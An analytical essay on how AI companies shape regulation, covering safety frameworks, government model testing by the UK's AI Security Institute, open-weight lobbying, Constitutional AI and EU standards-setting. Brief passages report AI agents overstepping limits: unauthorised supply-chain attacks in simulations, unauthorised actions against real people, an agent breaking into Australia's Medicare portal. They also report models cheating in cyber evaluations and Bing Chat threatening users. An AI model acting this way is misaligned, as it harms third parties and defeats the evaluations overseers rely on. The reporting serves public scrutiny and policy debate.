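Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explains that its commitments mainly concern the testing and development of future, more powerful models. The company had placed Claude on the second of its safety levels, which required only measures it already applied. A model on the third level would need much stronger security, and Anthropic would not release it if expert attackers could show a meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse.

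The sentence about current products is therefore consistent with a demanding policy. But a policy that doesn't restrict a company at first is easy to publish, and the company can revise it before the restrictions take effect, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause training. Anthropic also compared its policy to the safety testing that car and aircraft makers do before a sale. An aircraft maker can't sell an airliner until a regulator has certified the design, so the comparison is a better argument for a law than for a voluntary framework.

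### Who pays for the tests and who sees the results

Companies pay for some of the research meant to make evaluation mature. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI contribute to the AI Safety Fund, whose first grants went to technical work such as assessing ways to reduce severe risks. Meta has offered university researchers grants to create new benchmarks. Yew and Judge compare this system to the credit rating agencies, which had a motive to rate bonds highly because the issuing banks paid for the ratings.

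The comparison fits an evaluator whom a company hires to judge its own model. It fits grants to develop testing methods less well, because a better method may expose a weakness in the funder's product. The tobacco precedent also differs, because these grants fund research on the dangers themselves. Funders can still influence which dangers get attention, and a company may prefer research on future catastrophes to research on complaints about products it already sells.

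The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models for the government. Yew and Judge write that OpenAI and Anthropic have given it money, citing TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). TIME puts the institute's public funding at £100 million, about ten times the budget of its American counterpart. The companies' more important contribution was access to unreleased models, which they could withhold. British officials asked for full access to the models' weights, but the companies refused, and the officials decided that keeping them cooperative mattered more than getting the weights.

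In 2025, the main criticism of the institute was its secrecy. When it published its first results in May 2024, it declined to say which models it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. In January 2025, TIME reported that the institute often withheld its results and did not reveal whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Yew and Judge object that such a government institute could persuade the public that a private system of safety works. People would feel safer because officials had tested a model, even though they would not know what the officials had found.

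The institute had begun to name models by then. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart published joint evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But these were exceptions. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on research on more than 30 advanced systems, but the headlines and summaries of the institute's posts up to then had named only five.

In 2026 AISI published named results much more often, including these:

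| Published | Model | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | First model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | Second model to complete a simulated attack of this kind |
| July | Kimi K3 | Behind the leading closed American models in cyber capability |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models |
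| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Compromised the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run |

The institute was also open about the limits of these tests. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the network GPT-5.5 attacked had no active defences. In the December report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute disclosed that it had switched off the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network and that a setup mistake had given the models extra access at the start. It also published an account of an incident in which agents it was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

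This record weakens the claim that the institute serves to reassure the public. Its December findings supported OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical", which is unlikely to reassure people. The other half of TIME's criticism is stronger, because the institute can't compel a company to act on a finding, and a published test score doesn't show outsiders how the company responded.

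### When a demand for evidence becomes delay

Stephen Casper, who suggested the word "backburning" to Yew and Judge, examines the argument from immaturity at more length in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). The paper accepts that policy needs evidence but argues that insisting on strong evidence before passing any rule can make that evidence harder to get.

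Their first premise is that the evidence about AI is lopsided. Companies keep much of it to themselves. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat assistant threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. A developer can fairly easily train a model not to make openly prejudiced statements, but subtler prejudices remain in the associations it makes. Many tests meant to measure harmlessness actually track a model's general ability, so a company could appear to make progress on safety merely by building a more capable model. A record without accidents is also weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986.

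A legislature that waits for strong evidence will neglect harms that companies conceal or researchers can't easily measure. If a proposed rule would make companies disclose what they know, delaying it also keeps that evidence hidden.

To show how familiar the demand is, Casper and colleagues quote three claims that the evidence does not yet justify action, without naming the speakers. One comes from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, another from a 1990 paper in which Fred Singer opposed action on climate change, and the third from a 2024 letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress criticised SB 1047.

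The striking resemblance doesn't show that Lofgren, the third speaker, was wrong. By 1965 there was strong independent evidence that smoking caused cancer, whereas in 1984 or 2024 a person could ask for more evidence about a new danger because little existed. Lofgren was also a legislator with no product to protect. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against jumping to conclusions from quotations out of context. The history is more useful as a warning about open-ended demands for evidence. Tobacco companies could always ask for another study because nobody had agreed in advance how much evidence would be enough. S. J. Green, a head of research at British American Tobacco who helped run its campaign and later broke with the company, called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

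### Rules that produce evidence

The remedy that Casper and colleagues propose depends on distinguishing substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do with an AI system, as when a food law bans an ingredient. Process rules govern how the developer does it, as when a food law requires a label listing the contents. Not knowing the risks can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a good reason to require a label, which costs less and provides some of the missing information.

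They list 15 goals for such rules, including registering advanced models with the government, reporting serious incidents, documenting computing power and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully met nine of the goals and the United States only one, by having an AI safety institute. They also expect record-keeping requirements to change how companies behave. Lawyers now advise companies to be careful about recording dangers, because an opponent could use the records in court. If the law required the records, a company could protect itself only by managing the dangers well.

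Some of the 15 goals depend more on good tests than others do. A company can report an incident without any test, but an outside risk assessment is only as good as the assessor's methods. If those methods are poor, the assessor may declare a dangerous model safe, and the law will then create the false reassurance that Yew and Judge complain about.

One of the works the paper criticizes is a 2024 essay by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, who argued that policymakers should demand "a high evidentiary standard" before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues found the essay's goals too vague to tell when they had been met. They also complained that five of its authors had not disclosed their ties to companies, including Meta and Databricks.

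Bommasani and many of the same co-authors have since made their position more concrete, and this time they listed their company ties. They accept that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for evidence to prevent action, and say policymakers should not sit idle while evidence is scarce. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require major developers to tell the public more about their safety practices, and track harms after release. They also want governments to protect outside researchers, who often have to get round a safeguard to test it, which many companies' terms of service forbid. Several of them also helped write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) for a working group that advised Governor Newsom.

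The two sides now agree on most of what governments should do first, but they still differ over substantive rules. Bommasani's group wants to concentrate on marginal risk, while Casper and colleagues reply that any forecast of it will be partly speculative. Bommasani's group also suggests that governments agree in advance which evidence will lead to which response, as they do for natural disasters. Company safety frameworks already take this form. A law that did the same could stop requests for more evidence from being repeated forever.

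### One test, two standards of proof

A company can trust a test in its own decisions and oppose legal penalties based on the same test without contradicting itself. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 9 of those 10 along with 18 of the 90 harmless ones. Only a third of the 27 flagged models are dangerous. Extra safeguards for all 27 would be sensible if the burden is small compared with the harm they prevent, but fining all 27 developers would punish 18 whose models are harmless.

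In August 2026, OpenAI announced precautions for an upcoming model, Astra, because after early tests it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability. That uncertainty is a sound reason to take precautions, but a court could hardly impose a fine on the same basis.

The same arithmetic shows why an immature test offers little reassurance. If the test caught only 5 of the 10 dangerous models, 77 models would pass, including 5 dangerous ones. A pass would reduce the chance that a model was dangerous only from 10 per cent to about 6.5 per cent. A company that calls its tests immature can still treat a bad result as a reason for caution, but it should be slow to cite a good one as proof of safety.

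The best reason for keeping a particular test out of law is that a mistake in a statute is hard to correct, and AI tests go out of date quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The institute also found that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, and that they could do more when given more computing power. If a law had fixed the amount of computing power at an early level, a dangerous model could have passed because the test stopped too soon. A company can correct such an error in weeks, and Anthropic had reached version 3.3 of its framework by May 2026.

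Companies can use the same freedom to weaken a test that has become inconvenient. Legislators can also avoid writing a specific test into a statute. They can let an agency choose and update the tests, as Senator Warner's bill would have done. Or they can require each company to write a safety plan and be honest about the results, which Amodei in his letter called a major improvement "with very little downside".

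Some legal duties do not depend on mature safety tests. Nobody needed a benchmark to establish that an OpenAI agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal, and a law could have required the company to report the breach promptly. Companies could also be required to publish their test results and the conditions of each test. Publication is more valuable when the tests are poor, because outsiders can then find the mistakes. Such duties may still be too costly, or may reveal information that attackers could use. Amodei raised objections of this sort to SB 1047, saying that it gave companies too little time to report incidents and that people could abuse its whistleblower protections. Legislators can meet those objections by changing a deadline or a definition, without waiting for the science to mature.

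## Open models and automated alignment as grounds for lighter rules

Outsiders can check a company's safety tests more thoroughly if they can download the model and repeat the tests themselves. Companies that release models this way have cited that benefit and faster innovation when asking legislators for lighter rules. Yew and Judge class both open models and alignment techniques that rely on AI reviewers as change mechanisms.

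"Open" has no settled meaning for AI models. Yew and Judge use a scale from the researcher Irene Solaiman. At one end, a company keeps a model to itself. Further along, the public can use the model through a website or through other software that connects to it, but the company holds the weights and can end anyone's access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own computers and alter it, and the developer can't take it back. At the far end, the developer also publishes the training data.

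Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. A model's weights reveal less than source code does. They let a programmer run and adapt the model, but they don't show what data it was trained on. A company can therefore call a model open source while withholding information that a regulator or a copyright owner would want.

### The exemption in the AI Act

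The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no general exemption for open-source software. Google asked for one, calling such software "critically important to AI innovation". Yew and Judge write that the final Act included it. Article 2(12) excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. Article 5 bans certain practices, such as social scoring. Article 50 requires companies to label deepfakes and to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot.

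These exceptions remove most of the exemption's value, because the Act places few duties on any system outside those categories. A company that sells software for deciding which emergency patients to treat first has the same duties whether or not the software is open source, because the product is high-risk. A hobbyist who publishes an open-source spam filter qualifies for the exemption, but would have almost no duties without it.

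Article 53, which covers general-purpose models, offers more relief. Developers of these models must normally write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both duties, provided they publish the weights and describe the model's architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

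The case for lighter rules on open models is reasonable, because published information about them partly replaces the documents that the law would otherwise require. But those documents would describe where the training data came from in more detail than a published summary does.

Google, which gives away popular AI programming tools, wanted an exemption, and universities, volunteers and small companies also stood to gain from one. In 2023, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and others jointly asked the EU to protect open-source development. In California, the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle, asked for "discrete open-source exceptions" throughout SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed.

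### Meta's licence for Llama

Once a law favours open-source models, companies have a reason to use the term loosely. Meta calls its Llama models open source, and anyone can download their weights for free. But the licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, and it forbids certain uses. Meta also doesn't publish the training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, says Llama doesn't qualify because an open-source licence can't discriminate between users or purposes.

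Yew and Judge point out that several news outlets repeated Meta's description. They argue that this could help Meta qualify for a legal category with lighter rules without offering the transparency that people associate with open source. The user limit affects only a handful of very large companies, so most programmers would never notice it, but it lets Meta refuse a licence to its biggest rivals, which a true open-source licence would not allow.

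Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a licence does not count as free and open-source if it limits use to research, requires a separate licence for some commercial uses or restricts companies above a certain number of users. Llama's 700-million-user limit is a restriction of the last kind. The largest Llama 3.1 model would not have qualified for the exemption anyway, because Meta trained it with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

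The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission enforces this part of the Act, so a developer that relied on the "open source" label alone would be taking a risk. In Europe, Meta's use of the term has therefore not secured the advantage that Yew and Judge feared, though it still could under a law that does not define the term.

### The open-weights letter

In July 2026, American companies argued over whether openness made AI safer or more dangerous. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the model's success revived efforts within the Trump administration to ban such models, and a ban could have locked in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic.

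Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (22 July 2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Amodei argued that a developer can't revoke access to released weights, update their safeguards or prevent misuse. Trump adviser David Sacks was among those who warned that rules based on such concerns could protect the largest companies from competition.

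Two days later a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). Its 25 original signatories, including Meta, IBM and Palantir, said openness is perhaps "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that many researchers can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect. Closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect. The signatories conceded that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

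Google and OpenAI signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The list of signatories had passed 270 names by 3 August, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

| Company | Relevant business | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells chips for running open and closed models | Led the letter |
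| Microsoft | Rents out computing power, including for other companies' models | Led the letter |
| Meta | Released the weights of its Llama models | Signed on 24 July |
| Google | Sells access to mostly closed models and rents out computing power | Signed over the weekend |
| OpenAI | Sells access to mostly closed models | Warned about open weights, then signed over the weekend |
| Anthropic | Sells access to closed models only | Did not sign; opposed a ban but sought other restrictions |

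The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times investigation into the lobbying. Officials had considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that the two companies would use the issue to secure their market position, and organised a response. After the outcry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive.

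The White House then left open models largely alone. Its voluntary framework for reviewing new models includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Zhou reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026) that by mid-October the government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer for copying American models.

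This is better evidence of influence than Google's request to the EU, because officials were weighing specific restrictions and changed course after companies objected. The companies' case for openness may not have been the only reason for the change, since China's president, Xi Jinping, was due to visit in September and industry officials expected no harsh measures before then.

### Anthropic's position and its critics

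In a reply published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals and terrorists, since they are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. He accepted that a ban would "protect US AI companies from competition" but said this had "never been my goal".

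He also asked the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China, crack down on chip smuggling, and act against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. He called for mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release, with an exemption for less capable models from startups and universities.

In Techdirt (2026), Mike Masnick doubted that safety explained every item on the list. He argued that testing would catch a dangerous model however its developer had made it, so a crackdown on distillation would add nothing to safety and would only "kneecap cheaper competition". He also warned that mandatory testing could become a formality that only large companies can afford.

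The objection to the distillation measure does not address Amodei's main worry, which is that an authoritarian government could use powerful AI for repression or military dominance. Slowing Chinese developers might stop an army from using a model it had trained in secret, whereas a safety test before public release would not. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes a more precise criticism, observing that Anthropic sells models to the US government, including for defence, so Anthropic's complaint is about which state has the capability. The firm writes that this may be good American policy, but "it is not a safety argument".

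The two sides were also closer than the dispute suggested. Nvidia and its co-signatories defended distillation as a common technique but also wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models. Amodei endorsed that passage. They still disagreed about whether access to powerful models helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei considered the opposite at least as likely, especially in biology, where someone might create a dangerous virus quickly but a vaccination campaign takes years.

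The open-weight side has a stronger case in cybersecurity, because defenders can use a model to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, though they have to be quick. In a joint report with another committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. An American developer found that it could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. That developer competes with Zhipu, but the government's standards institute also called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released. The committee estimates that removing the model's safeguards would take a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

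The committee's remedies only partly address this danger. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committee recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and building up American open models. These steps could reduce dependence on China, or the risk of hidden flaws in the software American companies use, but they would not take Zhipu's model away from a hacker who had already downloaded it.

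In this dispute, companies appealed to openness or safety to support rules that suited them. Nvidia benefits if more companies run their own models, and the export controls Amodei supports would hurt its chip sales. Anthropic benefits if rivals can't train on Claude's answers. These interests are a reason to examine both arguments closely, but they don't show which is correct.

Some of the companies' actions fit their interests less neatly. Anthropic opposed the ban that would have helped it most, and its proposed testing would cover its own models. Its arguments also shifted with its situation. In June the government restricted access to two Anthropic models by users' nationality, and the company shut both down worldwide because it could not apply the rule on a shared cloud service. It objected that similar capabilities were widely available elsewhere. The Next Web compares this objection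 with the July letter because both treat restrictions as a burden on people who follow the rules. Anthropic could answer that a test for every developer is fairer than an order against one, but its June objection would also apply to any testing regime that China didn't join. Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective.

### A model that judges another model's answers

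Yew and Judge's remaining change mechanism is automated alignment. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in 2022, uses a model's judgments in place of many of those comparisons. It has two stages:

1. A model answers a harmful request, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticises its answer against a written principle and writes a better one. The developer trains the model on the improved answers.
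2. The model writes pairs of answers to further requests, and an AI judge picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle. The developer uses these choices to train a scoring system, then trains the model to earn high scores.

People still write the principles and examine the results. In the 2022 work, they also continued to compare answers for helpfulness.

Yew and Judge argue that describing such methods as free of human involvement hides the workers behind AI, makes liability less clear and lets automated checks stand in for human oversight. TIME reported in 2023 on some of these workers, Kenyans whom a contractor had paid less than $2 an hour to label violent and sexual text for OpenAI. Automation can spare people from reading such material, though it may also lead the public to think that nobody does this work any more. But Yew and Judge do not identify a labour rule that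 this impression has weakened.

### The European Parliament's archive

The argument's main evidence that automated alignment can replace oversight comes from *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025), an investigation by Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL). In October 2024 the European Parliament chose Claude to answer the public's questions about its historical archive. In documents that the ICCL obtained, the archive's staff wrote that Constitutional AI "ensures" that answers respect the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They also cited "compliance to the AI Constitutional approach" as a safeguard and relied on the method to prevent the processing of personal data.

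These statements are too strong. Training a model on principles makes some answers less likely but can't rule them out. It also can't establish whether Anthropic had the right to use the personal data in its training set. Shrishak asks why the Parliament assessed compliance with a company's method rather than with the GDPR and the AI Act, and reports that the Parliament carried out no risk assessment or data protection impact assessment. The Parliament did test Claude on 30 questions in French. By Shrishak's account, Claude wrongly named the first president of the European Commission as "Robert Schuman 7", possibly part of a Brussels street address.

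The documents support Yew and Judge's fear that officials may treat a supplier's training method as proof of safety. The archive's staff may have got their confidence from the supplier, since Anthropic's *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude* also lists Constitutional AI among the tool's key features, using the word "ensuring".

But this example is one archive's purchase of a search tool, and archive staff do not write laws. Nobody has shown that a legislator relaxed a rule because of Constitutional AI. The Parliament's duties under data protection law did not change, although it neglected them if Shrishak is right. Automated alignment is the least supported of Yew and Judge's six mechanisms, with a single documented example and no law shown to have been weakened.

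### Who is liable for an automated check

Yew and Judge's claim about liability draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who warned in 1996 that computers can create gaps in accountability because people blame the machine. If a human reviewer approves a dangerous answer, an injured person can at least ask who approved it and why, but when an automated judge approves one, no person made that decision.

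Courts can usually hold a company responsible for what its AI system does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had given a grieving customer wrong information about discounted fares. The Canadian tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that idea and ordered the airline to pay the customer.

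Automation can still make negligence harder to prove, because a company could cite its automated checks as evidence that it took reasonable care. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive reduces this problem for products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so someone injured by defective software doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not some other harms AI systems can cause, such as discrimination.

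The Parliament's archive has a more ordinary accountability problem. The Parliament told the Council that it had no direct contract with Anthropic. It used Claude through Amazon's cloud service, under a contract between Amazon and the European Commission. A citizen harmed by the tool might have to work out which of these four organisations was responsible, even if people had reviewed every answer in Claude's training.

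In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic instructs Claude to prioritise not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. The company is therefore not telling its customers that a well-trained model needs no supervision. But an instruction to a model doesn't entitle an injured person to compensation or specify who must supervise the model. If the archive's tool invented a crime and attributed it to a living politician, a court would use defamation law and the contracts between the four organisations to decide who should pay.

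## Standards written by industry and auditors paid by it

A company that can't stop a law may still influence what counts as obeying it. Safety laws often state a goal in general terms and leave the details to technical standards. Article 9 of the AI Act, for example, requires developers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level. If a standard defines that word loosely, companies can comply without protecting people much better than before, and no legislator has to vote for a weaker law. Companies can weaken an audit requirement in a similar way by choosing lenient auditors.

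Yew and Judge include making industry the technical authority among the functions of evaluations. Through standards and audits, that authority can acquire legal force.

### The presumption of conformity

Since 1985, EU product safety laws have set out essential requirements and relied on "harmonised standards" to explain how to meet them. For high-risk AI, the process has five steps:

1. The European Commission requests the standards. It did so in May 2023, before the AI Act passed, and issued an updated request in 2025.
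2. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, draft them. Their members are national standards bodies, and in 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, called JTC 21.
3. Anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry, after which the national bodies normally hold a formal vote.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
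5. Companies that follow the standard then enjoy a "presumption of conformity". Authorities assume that these companies meet the legal duties the standard covers, so anyone who disagrees has to show why.

A company may ignore the standard and prove its compliance some other way, but few will because it is harder. Most developers of high-risk systems also assess their own compliance, so in many cases nobody outside the company will check its work before the product goes on sale.

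The topics of the requested standards include risk management, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. The standards apply to systems used for tasks such as hiring, policing and running critical infrastructure. Developers of general-purpose models have a separate Code of Practice.

Earlier harmonised standards dealt with physical safety, such as how easily a toy catches fire. The AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights, according to academics cited in *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU. A laboratory can measure how fast a toy burns, but how much less accurate a hiring program may acceptably be for women than for men is a political judgement. Standards committees tend to avoid such judgements by specifying procedures instead of results. Kris Shrishak,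 who took part in the drafting for years, told the group that a company could complete every required step for finding and reducing bias "and then the harm may still be there". The chemical industry's Responsible Care codes had the same weakness.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the membership of JTC 21, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else attends or whom those people work for. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who said they were involved in the committee. It then added people whom others' posts described as members, and a few more from sources such as conference profiles, for a total of 143 names. Corporations employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei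 each had four current employees on the list.

The Commission put the total number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the share from corporations and consultancies could range from 39 to 68 per cent, depending on who the unidentified experts were. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online, but consultants are generally more likely than civil servants to advertise their expertise, so they may be overrepresented among the experts it identified.

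The committee's own figures suggest that industry experts are a minority. In March 2025 its working group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire. The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Yet in January 2025 the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

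Both counts could be accurate if "independents" includes consultants. When consultants are excluded from the industry total, corporations account for 38 per cent of the 143 names. However, neither count shows whose interests the consultants represent, because consultants don't have to disclose their clients.

In their own reply to the Ombudsman, CEN and CENELEC defended their openness but did not discuss the balance of members. They pointed to the public enquiry on each draft and to a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, which they said went beyond usual practice. They also confirmed that working documents should stay within the participating bodies.

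The number of participants may matter less than who writes the standards and who votes on them. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the drafting and at most five write the text. National bodies cast the votes, and a multinational can join one in every country where it has a branch. One expert described people from seven countries voicing very similar opinions, who turned out to "all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, though a head of delegation has to present the position agreed by the national members.

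Much of this evidence comes from anonymous interviews with people who were unhappy about the process. Companies also did not control the whole process. An association for small businesses led the working group on risk and quality management standards, and the European Trade Union Confederation led the group on inclusiveness. Civil society experts said they were improving the drafts, but the EU-funded groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment have no vote.

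### The dispute over the meaning of "risk"

The clearest sign of an attempt to weaken the Act through a standard is in quality management. Article 17 requires developers of high-risk systems to have procedures for keeping their products in line with the law. According to an expert who sat on both the European and international committees, large American technology companies pushed hard to use an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard.

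That standard defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, if a program wrongly rejects disabled job applicants, the company risks a lawsuit or bad publicity, which it could weigh against the money the program saves. The applicants are harmed just as much if nobody ever finds out. If the European standard had adopted the international definition, a company could have met its legal duty by managing the risk to itself.

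The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for this purpose. The committee wrote a different standard, EN 18286, and the consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The safeguard worked because the Commission had people who could recognise the problem, though the dispute delayed the start of work by more than a year. In February 2025 about a dozen officials had reviewed every draft standard for the Act and found several faults, including problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements.

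### Late standards and a later law

The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. The newsletter writer adamleonsmith attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject, limited resources and the need to reach agreement in an unusually large and diverse committee. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of stalling so that the work would stay with international bodies, where industry is stronger. They offered no direct proof, and the other explanations seem sufficient.

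The delay, whatever its cause, helped postpone the law. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes a Commission proposal to apply the high-risk rules only once standards and other support were available. Under such a rule, companies on the committee could have postponed their own obligations by working slowly. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards as one reason for amending the Act. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duties for systems used in areas such as hiring and policing now start 16 months later, on 2 December 2027, and that other high-risk duties start in August 2028.

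Article 41 of the Act allows the European Commission to write its own "common specifications" if the standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Having draft specifications ready for use would have reduced the pressure to postpone the law.

To make up time, CEN and CENELEC announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a draft could skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well, and that they would leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. A consumer group could therefore point out a real flaw and still see that flaw included in a standard with legal effect.

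EN 18286, the first standard written for the Act, came out in July 2026. It gained legal effect on 14 October, when its reference appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It is part of a larger set, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists risk management, cybersecurity and logging among the areas covered. The standards in those areas will show more directly how much protection is required, since a company can have an orderly management system and still sell a poor product.

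Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

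The Commission had rejected the campaigners' proposal to apply the rules that govern its own expert groups. Those rules require members to have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that makes AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That need justifies letting the companies' engineers take part, but it doesn't justify concealing who employs them. The Commission was monitoring the drafting, yet it admitted that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

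### Clark and Hadfield's regulatory markets

Private bodies can also inspect AI companies. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar then at the University of Toronto, also advised OpenAI.

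Their example is a commercial drone with a vision system that attackers could fool using a specially altered image. In a regulatory market, the government might set a maximum rate of accidents from such attacks. Private regulators would devise tests and rules to keep accidents within that limit, then compete to sell their services to drone companies. Each company would have to buy from one regulator, but could choose which. The government would supervise the private regulators and take away the licence of any regulator whose clients had too many accidents.

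Clark and Hadfield distinguish this from self-regulation because the government chooses the outcome. They argue that governments alone can't design good rules for AI, because they move more slowly than the technology and have less money to spend. In 2017 the US National Science Foundation, which said it provided 83 per cent of public funding for computer science research, spent about $6 billion in total. Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development that year. Competing regulators could attract some of the talent and investment that now goes into building AI.

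The scheme depends on the government being able to tell a good private regulator from a lax one. It probably could with drones, because there would be enough minor accidents to compare. But a private regulator responsible for preventing an AI-assisted pandemic might have a perfect record for ten years whether its tests were excellent or worthless. Drone companies, like AI companies, would have some reason to prefer the most lenient regulator, but accident statistics would reveal its leniency much sooner.

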